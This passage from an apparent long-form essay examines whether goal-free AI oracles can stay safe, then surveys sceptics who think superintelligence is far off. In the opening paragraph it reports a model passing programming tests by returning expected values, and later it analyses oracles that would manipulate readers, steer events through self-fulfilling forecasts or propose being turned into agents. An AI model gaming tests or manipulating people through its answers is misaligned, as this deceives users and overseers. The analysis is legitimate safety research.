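Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more weight on training in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AIs instead of designing them, and that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but training rewarded cheating that went undetected. The argument is good for systems trained by reinforcement on long tasks and weaker for a predictor that learns from a fixed record, though some risk remains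 there too. Gwern took the worry more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate an agent.

### Whether agents are more intelligent

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate. Where acting doesn't help, it can match the tool, and where acting does help, it can do better. If T is the set of possible tools, A is the larger set of possible agents and S is any measure of performance, then

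max S over A ≥ max S over T

since adding candidates can't lower a maximum.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers get whatever their training happens to find. Gwern states two of the assumptions needed for it to hold for trained systems. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. The argument also assumes that an agent that can behave like a tool will do so when that works best, but the agent's goals may give it a reason not to, and then its answers could be less trustworthy than a tool's. Finally, the proof allows a tie, and Gwern accepts that someone could agree with it and still think that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

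The case depends on how much acting helps. Gwern counts many things as actions. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to look at again and how long to keep computing. During training, software can choose which examples to practice on. For instance, a classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from another cat than from another dog. Gwern shows convincingly that such choices improve performance, but most have no effect outside the computer, so an oracle could make them too. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern presents this as the advantage of an agent over a tool, but those games took place on a simulated board, and a developer could train a program this way and then use it only to recommend moves.

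This reply fails where nobody can simulate the subject well enough. In Gwern's example, a record of a robot arm's random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system could hardly learn gripping from it. Similarly, somebody has to test a new antibiotic on bacteria. But an oracle could name the most informative experiment, people could run it, and the results could go into the next round of training. The oracle would get much of the information an agent would get, but later. So for experiments that people can run, the capability argument is largely about speed.

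### The person in the loop

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much speed there is to gain. If one step takes a share h of the total time, removing it completely multiplies output by

1 / (1 − h)

Suppose a hospital's system needs nine hours to work out a treatment, and a doctor needs one hour to check it. Removing the doctor saves 10% of the time, the figure Gwern gives, and raises output by about 11%. Few hospitals would accept the risk for such a small gain. If the system becomes a hundred times faster, it needs only 5.4 minutes, and each case takes 65.4 minutes with the doctor. Removing the doctor would then let the hospital handle about 12 times as many cases. The doctor works as fast as before, but keeping the doctor now reduces output far more because the system is faster.

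People can introduce errors as well as delays. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

Karnofsky expected AI to develop as a source of advice because he saw that as the natural form of software. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without a user's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. He argued that people think of software as advisory because they see only the part that gives advice. Gwern adds that customers mostly want results rather than advice. Drivers, for example, want to reach their destination and would be glad not to have to drive.

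The strength of this argument depends on the kind of work. If a drug trial takes two years, a week spent reading the oracle's answer adds only about 1% to the time. Genewein and colleagues note that chemical reactions and other physical processes limit how fast even a very advanced AI could confirm new science, so a human reader adds little delay in such fields. In high-frequency trading, by contrast, a person who accounted for half the delay in each decision would halve the firm's potential speed. But removing people from fast trading can also be dangerous. Gwern mentions the debacle at the trading firm Knight Capital, which he finds unsurprising in an industry that can't keep many people in its decision loops.

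Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects there will always be pressure to adopt them. He also cites Eric Drexler's opposing view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* argued that if researchers are going to cooperate on safe AI at all, agreeing to build only oracles would be as easy as agreeing on anything else. Another commenter replied that nobody knows yet who would have to cooperate.

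### From answers to actions

Anyone who has an oracle program can turn it into an agent. As with Tallinn's "master" program, a few lines of code can repeatedly query the oracle for the best next step and carry it out, and the agent's goal is whatever its owner typed in. Karnofsky found it reassuring that a programmer can decide whether software explains the best action or carries it out, but anyone else who has the program can make the same decision.

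Armstrong thought the tool itself might suggest building such an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines someone asking it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI, which may well be the most useful one. So for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan might also be less direct, and lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

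One commenter replied that a tool told to do something finite and then stop has no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. That seems right, but the danger comes from asking for open-ended plans. The answer to "What is the chance that these two drugs will clear the infection?" is a probability, which cannot include a proposal to create an agent.

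A theorem from Google DeepMind connects agents and predictors from the other direction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently general agent must have learned to predict its environment. Their setting is a finite world in which each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability P, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. An observer who knows only how the agent chooses can then estimate each P with an error of at most

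√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 7.5 percentage points when n is 101, and about 0.75 points when n is 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. For example, a robot might push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. If the robot first presses a left button, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes. If it first presses a right button, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. A competent robot will press right when k is 40 and left when k is 90. It switches at about 70, so its choices reveal the door's probability without anyone asking for it.

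Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method's estimates still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can't fully observe.

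The theorem shows that a general agent contains a predictor, or world model, but not that a predictor contains an agent. A printed table of every transition probability would be a perfect model of the robot's world, yet it would do nothing. Somebody would have to add a goal and a planning procedure to make it an agent. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to work out good behavior for any well-defined objective without further interaction with the environment. They describe passive oracles as essentially world models, so the theorem supports the claim that an oracle can be turned into an agent, but not that this happens by itself.

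In one way the theorem helps the other side, because if people can extract a world model from any general agent, they could use the agent's knowledge without letting it act. The theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

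Even an oracle that never proposes a plan can affect what it predicts. Suppose it publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run this week. If the published number is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 30% or higher, many depositors rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 90%. Only 5% and 90% would still be correct after everyone had read them. Accuracy can't determine which of the two the oracle publishes, but publishing 90% would probably destroy the bank.

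Economists have long known that banks can have two such outcomes. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) explains that it makes sense for each depositor to run if they expect the others to. In the basic theory, any signal that everyone sees and believes can set off a run, even if it carries no economic information, so a trusted oracle's forecast could do so.

Something has to determine which number the oracle publishes, and its developers may have built that in without noticing. A common way to score a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For a self-consistent forecast p, the average score is

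p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is −0.20 at 5% and −0.33 at 90%. Training that maximizes this score favors 5%, because calm is easier to predict. But this is luck. If the two self-consistent numbers were 10% and 95%, the scores would be −0.33 and −0.20, and the higher-scoring forecast would be the one that starts the run.

When a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast can be inaccurate. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 15% plus half the published forecast. Only a forecast of 30% is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the chance it produces, since 15% plus half of 30% is 30%. If the penalty is the squared error, publishing 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21. Publishing 0% lowers the true chance to 15% and the average penalty to 0.15. The false forecast scores better, even though squared error rewards honesty when forecasts have no effect. In *Incentivizing honest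 performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, apart from forecasts of complete certainty. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that ordinary scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

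If training favors one self-consistent answer over others because of its consequences, the oracle is steering events and is an agent by the usual definition. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, goes further and treats any choice among such answers as an act. He argues that a capable system could in principle skew any rule it uses to choose toward outcomes it happens to favor.

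Work by Oesterheld and colleagues contains a good reply to this. Some training methods never compare the outcomes. They treat the latest results as fixed, adjust the forecast to match them, publish it and repeat. In the paper's bank example, depositors react smoothly to the forecast, and the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the first published forecast is 50%, the true chance is 47.6%, and repeated adjustment brings the forecast down to 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the true chance is 71.8%, and the forecast climbs to 90%. The first forecast determines what happens to the bank, and the training doesn't favor either result. An oracle trained this way has as much influence as one that steers events, but it isn't aiming at any outcome.

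Some warnings have the opposite problem, because no number the oracle publishes would be accurate. Suppose a bridge has a 40% chance of collapsing this year if it stays open and a 1% chance if the city closes it. The city will close it if the oracle publishes 20% or more. Any number in that range therefore makes the true chance 1%, while any lower number leaves it at 40%. This can happen only because the city's reaction jumps at 20%. If the city instead diverted traffic gradually, so that each published point lowered the true risk by a point, then a published risk of 20% would be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a continuous reaction always has at least one self-consistent answer. But closing a bridge or evacuating a town is usually an all-or-nothing decision.

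Heitzig's remedy is to have the oracle report the smallest set of probabilities whose members are exactly those that could result if people acted on the set, on any part of it, or on no answer at all. For the bridge, the set is 1% and 40%. If the oracle says nothing, the bridge stays open and the probability is 40%. If it announces 40%, the bridge is closed and the probability falls to 1%. The rule leaves the oracle no choice of answer. For the bank, however, the same rule gives only 5% if depositors stay calm when the oracle is silent, so the rule can favor whatever would have happened without a forecast. Heitzig acknowledges that it may leave out some self-consistent numbers, and offers a variant that includes them all. People still have to choose between the two rules, but they can do so publicly and in advance.

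The mayor might prefer a separate forecast for each decision, such as 40% if the bridge stays open and 1% if it closes. This is more useful, but nobody can check the forecast for the option the city rejects. Suppose the true risk of leaving the bridge open were only 15%. An oracle trained for high scores could get the bridge closed by publishing 40%, then score well on the easy forecast of 1%. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier work showing that basing decisions on forecasts can create this kind of incentive.

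### Scoring the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the incentive to manipulate people even from an oracle that is already an agent. They assume the worst, a reward-seeking superintelligence for which at least one possible answer would lead to its release. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows. After the oracle has answered, a random device erases a small share of the answers, say 1%, before anyone can read them. For these answers, an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the oracle. The other 99% earn nothing. The oracle shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

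R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates. An answer that manipulates its readers gains nothing, because the oracle earns a reward only when there are no readers. Its best answer is its honest estimate of what will happen if nobody sees the answer.

This works very well for the bridge. The oracle's answer is 40%, which is exactly what the mayor wants to know before deciding whether to close it. The design works badly when people want to know what will happen after they have read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody read a forecast, the profits were 25, 24 and so on down to zero. When people did read it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast.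 A company that would have earned 6, with a forecast of 6, therefore earned 7.8. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, and more training couldn't help. Heitzig objects to all such questions because the assumption that nobody would read the answer is false once somebody has read it.

The oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can check, and somebody has to produce the result after an erasure. To score a forecast about a treatment, for example, doctors must test the treatment without having seen the forecast. They also can't put the erased question to a second oracle, because the first might expect this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. And since the oracle learns only from erased answers, at an erasure rate of 1% it learns from one question in a hundred.

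Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". The oracle must also maximize only its reward for the current question. Otherwise, it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Because people always read the answers, this design can still produce self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, naming the stock that will rise most next week may make it rise.

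### What the arguments can establish

Genewein and colleagues write that high cognitive ability can in theory be separated from agency, and that an oracle could perhaps answer at a superintelligent level without goals of its own. But they also write that an oracle in a persistent world, such as a language model that answers questions, is an agent whose actions are text. Even if its only goal were to minimize future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

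The two statements are compatible because they use "agent" in different senses. In the second, an agent is anything whose outputs affect a world it continues to interact with. The incentive they describe also requires the system to have a goal that covers future errors. A predictor that learns only from a fixed record has no such goal unless training produces one by accident.

Only the argument about search and the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts could show that a superintelligent oracle is impossible in principle. The argument about search fails unless the search is for effects on the world. Self-fulfilling forecasts do limit what an oracle can do, because for some questions no oracle, however intelligent, can give a single accurate answer without choosing between outcomes. But this limit applies only to particular questions. Publishing the answer doesn't change a proof, the structure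 of a protein or the cause of a past epidemic. An oracle could far surpass human experts on nearly every subject and still have to give two numbers when asked about a bank run.

Gwern's capability argument bears on whether a superintelligent oracle is possible only if some knowledge comes from acting and people can't act on the oracle's behalf. Otherwise, it is about delay. The arguments from competition and easy conversion concern only whether people would build oracles and keep them as oracles. They are also the hardest to answer with a better design, because the owner of a predictor with no goals can still want it to act.

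## The case that machines are still short of animals and superintelligence is far off

The arguments so far assume that somebody will build a system with superhuman knowledge. Some prominent researchers think today's methods won't produce one, because the resulting systems lack abilities that cats and squirrels have. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Rodney Brooks have each argued something like this, but they disagree about what is missing.

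A recent proof challenged the view that superintelligence is far off. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that was the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that it would arrive soon and that people should refuse to hand society over to it.

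LeCun replied to Musk that he had just learned we have superintelligence but still no car that can drive itself everywhere, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). He added that today's robots come nowhere near what an eight-year-old can do without training, and that it was better not to bring up cats. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports that he called an AI that can't drive "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence.

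### LeCun on language and the physical world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks. He left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which has raised $1.03 billion to pursue his alternative to language models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

Yann LeCun thinks people are misled by language because it seems like the height of human intelligence, when it is one of the easier things to predict. Text is a sequence of symbols from a finite list. In English the list has about 50,000 word fragments, so a model can give each of them a probability of coming next. Nobody can do the same for video. Even a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, and much of what comes next depends on things outside the picture. In Lex Fridman Podcast's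 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, recorded in March 2024, LeCun gives the example of a camera panning around a room. A system might guess that a wall is coming up, but it can't work out the texture of the carpet from what it has seen so far.

LeCun argues that animals cope with this because they have a world model that covers even actions they are only considering. A cat on the floor can work out that pushing off the wall will get it to the top of a cupboard. LeCun says language models don't make such predictions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint in April 2026 that almost none of the systems now sold as agents can predict the outcome of their own actions.

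That complaint is in tension with the theorem by Richens and colleagues that general agents contain world models. If a coding agent can do that with software, it has a world model of software. But the theorem covers only the environment in which the agent succeeds, so an agent could have a good model of software and a very poor one of kitchens. LeCun's complaint is therefore stronger for kitchens than for software.

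In the 2024 interview he also said that language models "can't really reason" and certainly can't plan. That view is very hard to maintain after the Riemann proof. By February 2026 he had already conceded that systems that write code, and perhaps those that do some kinds of mathematics, do more than retrieve what people have written. He added that these are mostly fields where reasoning means manipulating symbols.

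LeCun made his best-known remark about timing the same month, at the India AI Impact Summit. Asked whether we are on a path to creating the smartest mind humanity has ever known, and whether that would happen in our lifetime, he replied, in Dailymotion's transcript, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) printed only the last four words and described the question as being about the near term. The full answer is much milder. LeCun was 65, so "possibly not in mine" is compatible with superintelligence in the 2040s. Later in the conversation he said "we're still very far from that", corrected himself to "we're getting close", and ruled out superintelligent systems within two years. He has no doubt that superintelligence will come, and said so at another Indian event that month,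 adding "But not through LLMs", according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*.

### Counting synapses and bytes

LeCun supports his view with two calculations. The first, which Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces and criticizes, compares the size of a cat's brain with the size of a model. A cat has about 800 million neurons, and LeCun allows 2,000 synapses (connections) for each:

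800 million × 2,000 = 1.6 trillion synapses

By unofficial accounts, GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. A parameter is the strength of one connection in an artificial network, so GPT-4 had about as many connections as a cat's brain. LeCun asked why GPT-4 was not as smart as a cat, and concluded that something "conceptually big" must be missing.

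The inputs are uncertain. IBM researchers who simulated a cortex of roughly this size in 2009 assumed about 8,000 synapses per neuron, which would give the cat 6.4 trillion. Language Log objects that a synapse, with the living cells on either side of it, is far more complicated than a single number in a model, which would make the cat's brain effectively larger. On the other hand, two of the blog's readers noted that much of a cat's brain keeps its heart beating, coordinates its legs and processes what it sees and hears, so only part of it is available for anything like reasoning.

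Even with better inputs, the calculation wouldn't support the conclusion, because the same reasoning fails in reverse. If a cat has as many connections as GPT-4, its inability to summarize a newspaper doesn't imply that cats are missing something conceptually big, since they have had no reason to learn to read. The calculation does show that the number of connections doesn't determine which abilities a network has, but not whether GPT-4 lacked a cat's abilities because of its design or because its developers trained it on text.

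The other calculation compares the data a four-year-old has seen with the text a model trains on. LeCun has updated it since 2024, and the newer version comes from a computer vision conference lecture that 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026) published in Chinese that September.

| | March 2024 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes | 30 trillion tokens of 2 to 3 bytes |
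| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 6 to 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Rate of the optic nerves | 20 million bytes a second | 2 million bytes a second |
| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Total seen by the child | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's total divided by text | about 58 | less than 2 |

(The Chinese text prints 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours. LeCun's earlier figure of 16,000 gives the total he states.)

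In 2024 LeCun estimated that a child had seen over fifty times as much data as a language model. By 2026 he described the two amounts as about equal. Models now train on more text, but most of the change comes from his new estimate of how much data the optic nerves carry, which is a tenth of the old one. He concludes from both comparisons that text alone can't lead to human-level intelligence.

The podcaster Lex Fridman objected in 2024 that language is already compressed. The quantity of visual data can't be what matters. A child who stares at a ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes by the newer estimate, as many as several thousand books contain, and learns almost nothing from them. Children who are blind from birth get practically none of the bytes in the table, yet they grow up able to reason and understand the physical world well.

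In his reply to Fridman, LeCun argued, without relying on byte counts, that intelligence needs grounding in some reality because an environment is much richer than anything people can express in words. He allowed that this reality could be simulated. That matters because a program that tries millions of proof steps and finds out which ones a checker accepts also gets feedback that can prove it wrong.

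### Sutton, Karpathy and Brooks

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "a small veneer on the surface". A squirrel learns by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting, without being shown the right answer. A language model learns what a person would say next, which Sutton distinguishes from learning what will happen next. When the model tells a user something false, nothing in the world corrects it, and its weights don't change in ordinary use.

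Sutton also says that a system without goals isn't intelligent, because he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a perfectly disinterested oracle would have no intelligence, however good its answers were, so this part of the disagreement is about what the word means. His point about correction is more substantial, but a system can receive corrections without acting. A proof checker can reject its proofs, and its forecasts of rain can be checked against the weather.

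Sutton and LeCun agree that language models are a dead end but disagree about what should replace them. LeCun points out that babies under three months can hardly grasp objects, so they must learn a great deal by watching. Sutton thinks learning is mainly about the consequences of one's own actions. Oracles are much more plausible on LeCun's view, because developers can show a machine recordings without letting it act.

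Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the computer vision team for Tesla's self-driving software, is a milder sceptic. In October 2025 he told Patel that AI developers are building ghosts rather than animals. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, which is too soon to have learned by trial and error. Most of that ability came from evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate text that people have put on the internet, which Karpathy considers a crude but practical substitute. The result is a different kind of mind, and he doesn't think it has to become an animal to be useful.

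He did think agents would need about a decade to work properly, because they couldn't keep learning from experience, handled computers badly, and weren't reliable enough. At Tesla he had seen how long it takes to go from a demonstration that works 90% of the time to a product that works 99.9% of the time, with each extra nine taking about as much effort as the one before. But his view of coding agents changed quickly. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. That is one person's experience with one kind of work, but it is the kind he had in mind when he called the agents of October 2025 inadequate.

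In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, uses two videos from a Swedish laboratory to show how much dexterity depends on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb, and she takes four times as long, fumbling in the box and failing to pick up a match from the table. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and robots have nothing like this. Tesla and the robotics company Figure nevertheless plan to teach their humanoids manual skills from video of people at work.

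Supporters of that plan point to speech recognition, image labeling and language models, where large networks succeeded by learning from large amounts of data. Brooks replies that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep voices intelligible. Image systems are built on the assumption that a cat looks the same in any corner of a picture. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

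Sutton argued in his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research that general methods with more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. Brooks published a rebuttal six days later.

One reader of Brooks's dexterity essay noted that experts had also expected language to be impossible for a machine that had never seen or touched the things words refer to. Brooks admits in the essay that the success of language models surprised him too. That should lower confidence in arguments that the data lack an essential ingredient. But language models had the whole internet to learn from, and no comparable collection of touch data exists.

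Brooks's worries about deployment concern physical safety and don't depend on learning. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass goes up eightfold, and so does the energy it needs for the same movements. Today's walking robots balance by pumping in energy through powerful motors, and when one falls, its legs can hit a bystander hard. Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking robot.

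Sutton, Karpathy and Brooks made all these arguments before the proofs of autumn 2026. The proofs are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what people have written, but they have almost no bearing on whether a robot can light a match.

### Whether superintelligence needs what a cat has

Without the differences, the sceptics' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Animals learn new physical tasks quickly, predict what their actions will do, and move skillfully in places they have never seen.
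2. Current methods don't produce systems with these abilities.
3. Superintelligence requires these abilities.
4. Therefore, current methods won't produce superintelligence.

The conclusion that superintelligence is far off also depends on better methods being slow to arrive. LeCun told his audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path toward human-level intelligence. His reason was that AI has always turned out harder than people expected.

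Whether a superintelligent system needs a cat's abilities depends on what it is for, even if it is an agent. An agent that nurses patients or repairs roofs needs nearly all of them, but one that works entirely in software needs far fewer and could pay people to do physical work. An agent that met Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, however, would have to be able to get physical work done well, either by itself or through people.

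An oracle doesn't need to balance, grip or jump, but it might still need some of the other abilities on the list. If a surgeon asks whether a stitch will hold when the patient coughs, the oracle has to predict how tissue behaves under a sudden load. If a new infection has affected only twelve people so far, the oracle has to learn a lot from very little data, which LeCun thinks animals do far better than machines. He measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn, not by how much it knows.

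But slow learning might matter less for an oracle than for a cat. A cat has to learn from its own few falls, while an oracle can draw on every related infection ever written about, so twelve new patients may be enough for it to choose among explanations it already has. This fails when the new infection is unlike anything on record, which is when a superintelligent oracle would be most valuable.

A superintelligent oracle should have better answers about robotics than the experts do. Engineers have been trying to build a dexterous hand for over sixty years. If they could ask a machine for a design and get one that worked, the gap between machines and cats would soon close. The failure of today's robots is therefore some evidence that no such oracle exists yet. It is weak evidence about whether one could exist, because roboticists also lack data and durable parts, and even a perfect design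 takes time to manufacture and test.

LeCun himself describes a future similar to the one proponents of oracles want. At the India summit he predicted that everyone would manage a staff of machines that "might be smarter than us" and would do what we tell them, just as politicians and professors already work with people smarter than they are.

### Testing machines on what animals do

The most direct tests copy experiments from animal psychology. In 2019, Matthew Crosby and colleagues introduced the Animal-AI environment, in which a player looks for food in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes. In a detour task, the player can see the food behind a transparent barrier and has to move away from the food to reach it. In an object permanence task, the food rolls out of sight, and the player has to look for it where it disappeared.

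Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2022) tested 52 children aged six to ten in the arena and compared them with 30 programs from a 2019 competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation and both did badly at using tools, but the children did much better at detours, finding hidden food, and working out where food must be by ruling out the other places. In 2024 another team from the same research community let language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, control the player by writing short commands. The models completed some of the tasks without special training but did worse than the children.

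Those models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The arena also leaves out most of what is hard about being an animal, such as coordinating muscles and dealing with things that are slippery, soft or alive.

Other researchers use a method from infant psychology to test whether a model expects the world to behave normally. Babies look longer at impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and a model's prediction error can serve as a similar measure of surprise. Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues reported in 2025 that V-JEPA, a model trained only on video, picked out the impossible video in 98% of the pairs in one such test. The language models they tried, which could also take in video, scored close to chance. Later that year, on a harder version of the test with more complex and realistic scenes, most models scored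 about 50%, which is what guessing would score, while people were almost always right.

V-JEPA uses the design that LeCun proposes in place of language models. During training, software hides part of a video. One network summarizes the visible part as a list of numbers, and another predicts the summary of the hidden part. Because the model predicts a summary instead of every pixel, it can leave out unpredictable details, such as those of a carpet, and keep what can be predicted, such as where a falling cup will be.

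Its successor, V-JEPA 2, can control a robot. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the developers first trained it on over a million hours of internet video, without any information about actions. They then added less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it how a robot arm's movements change the scene. Given a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place, the software predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements. It picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, makes the first movement, and repeats the process. The developers tested this on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, and Meta reported success in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it down elsewhere.

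The first stage produced a predictor trained only on observations. Adding a goal picture and a search through movements turned it into an agent, much as a few lines of code would turn an oracle into one.

LeCun often asks why no car can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. But the 17-year-old has already spent at least 68,000 waking hours learning how objects move, if LeCun's figure for small children holds for older ones. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot data because it had first been trained on a million hours of video, about sixty times what a four-year-old has seen. With that training, it can usually get a robot arm to move a cup. So the method LeCun recommends still learns more slowly than people do, which is his criticism of other methods. Tech Times reports that preprints from his circle in May 2026 gave theoretical support for his approach, and that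 current models remain brittle.

Robots that learn from demonstrations have made more visible progress. In the usual method, as Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson describes it, people steer a robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a network learns to copy them. In 2025 Holson proposed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, as a kind of Olympics for humanoid robots. They include hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. In December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots, which have simple two-fingered grippers, had managed several of these tasks, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. After extra training on each task, the robots succeeded in about half of their attempts.

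That result weakens Brooks's case that robots can't learn such tasks without a rich sense of touch. It weakens LeCun's case less, since an eight-year-old can wash a pan without hours of demonstrations and doesn't fail half the time. Household robot products lag behind what has been demonstrated. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus mentions two damning reviews of an early household robot. Andhrajyothy reports that Musk recently acknowledged that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, still has problems with safety, design and durability that will keep production slow.

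Self-driving cars are more capable than LeCun's jokes suggest. Driverless taxis carry passengers, but only in certain areas and conditions, which engineers call level 4. Level 5 would mean driving anywhere a person can, and no car does that. LeCun was more careful in his September lecture, where he said that the cars close to level 4 rely on a lot of hand-built engineering, including explicit models of the world, rather than on imitation alone.

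Machines now match or surpass animals at recognizing objects in pictures, finding routes and walking over rough ground. LeCun grants that engineers can build a robot strong and agile enough to leap to the top of a cupboard as a cat does. But no robot can look around an unfamiliar room, decide that the leap is possible and make it on the first try. Machines are also clearly behind animals at handling soft or slippery things and at learning a new physical skill from a few attempts.

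Nobody has a good test for some abilities. A stray cat can feed itself, avoid traffic, find shelter and raise kittens for years without help. No benchmark tests whether a robot can look after itself for even a month. Attentiveness is also very hard to score, though it is easy to notice in a dog. *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026) quotes Brooks as writing that a robot that seems "as intelligent, as attentive" as a dog is much harder to make than most people imagine.

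### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have made animals so good at seeing and moving that people don't notice how difficult these tasks are. People find abstract reasoning hard, he thought, because it is recent and their brains aren't well adapted to it. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

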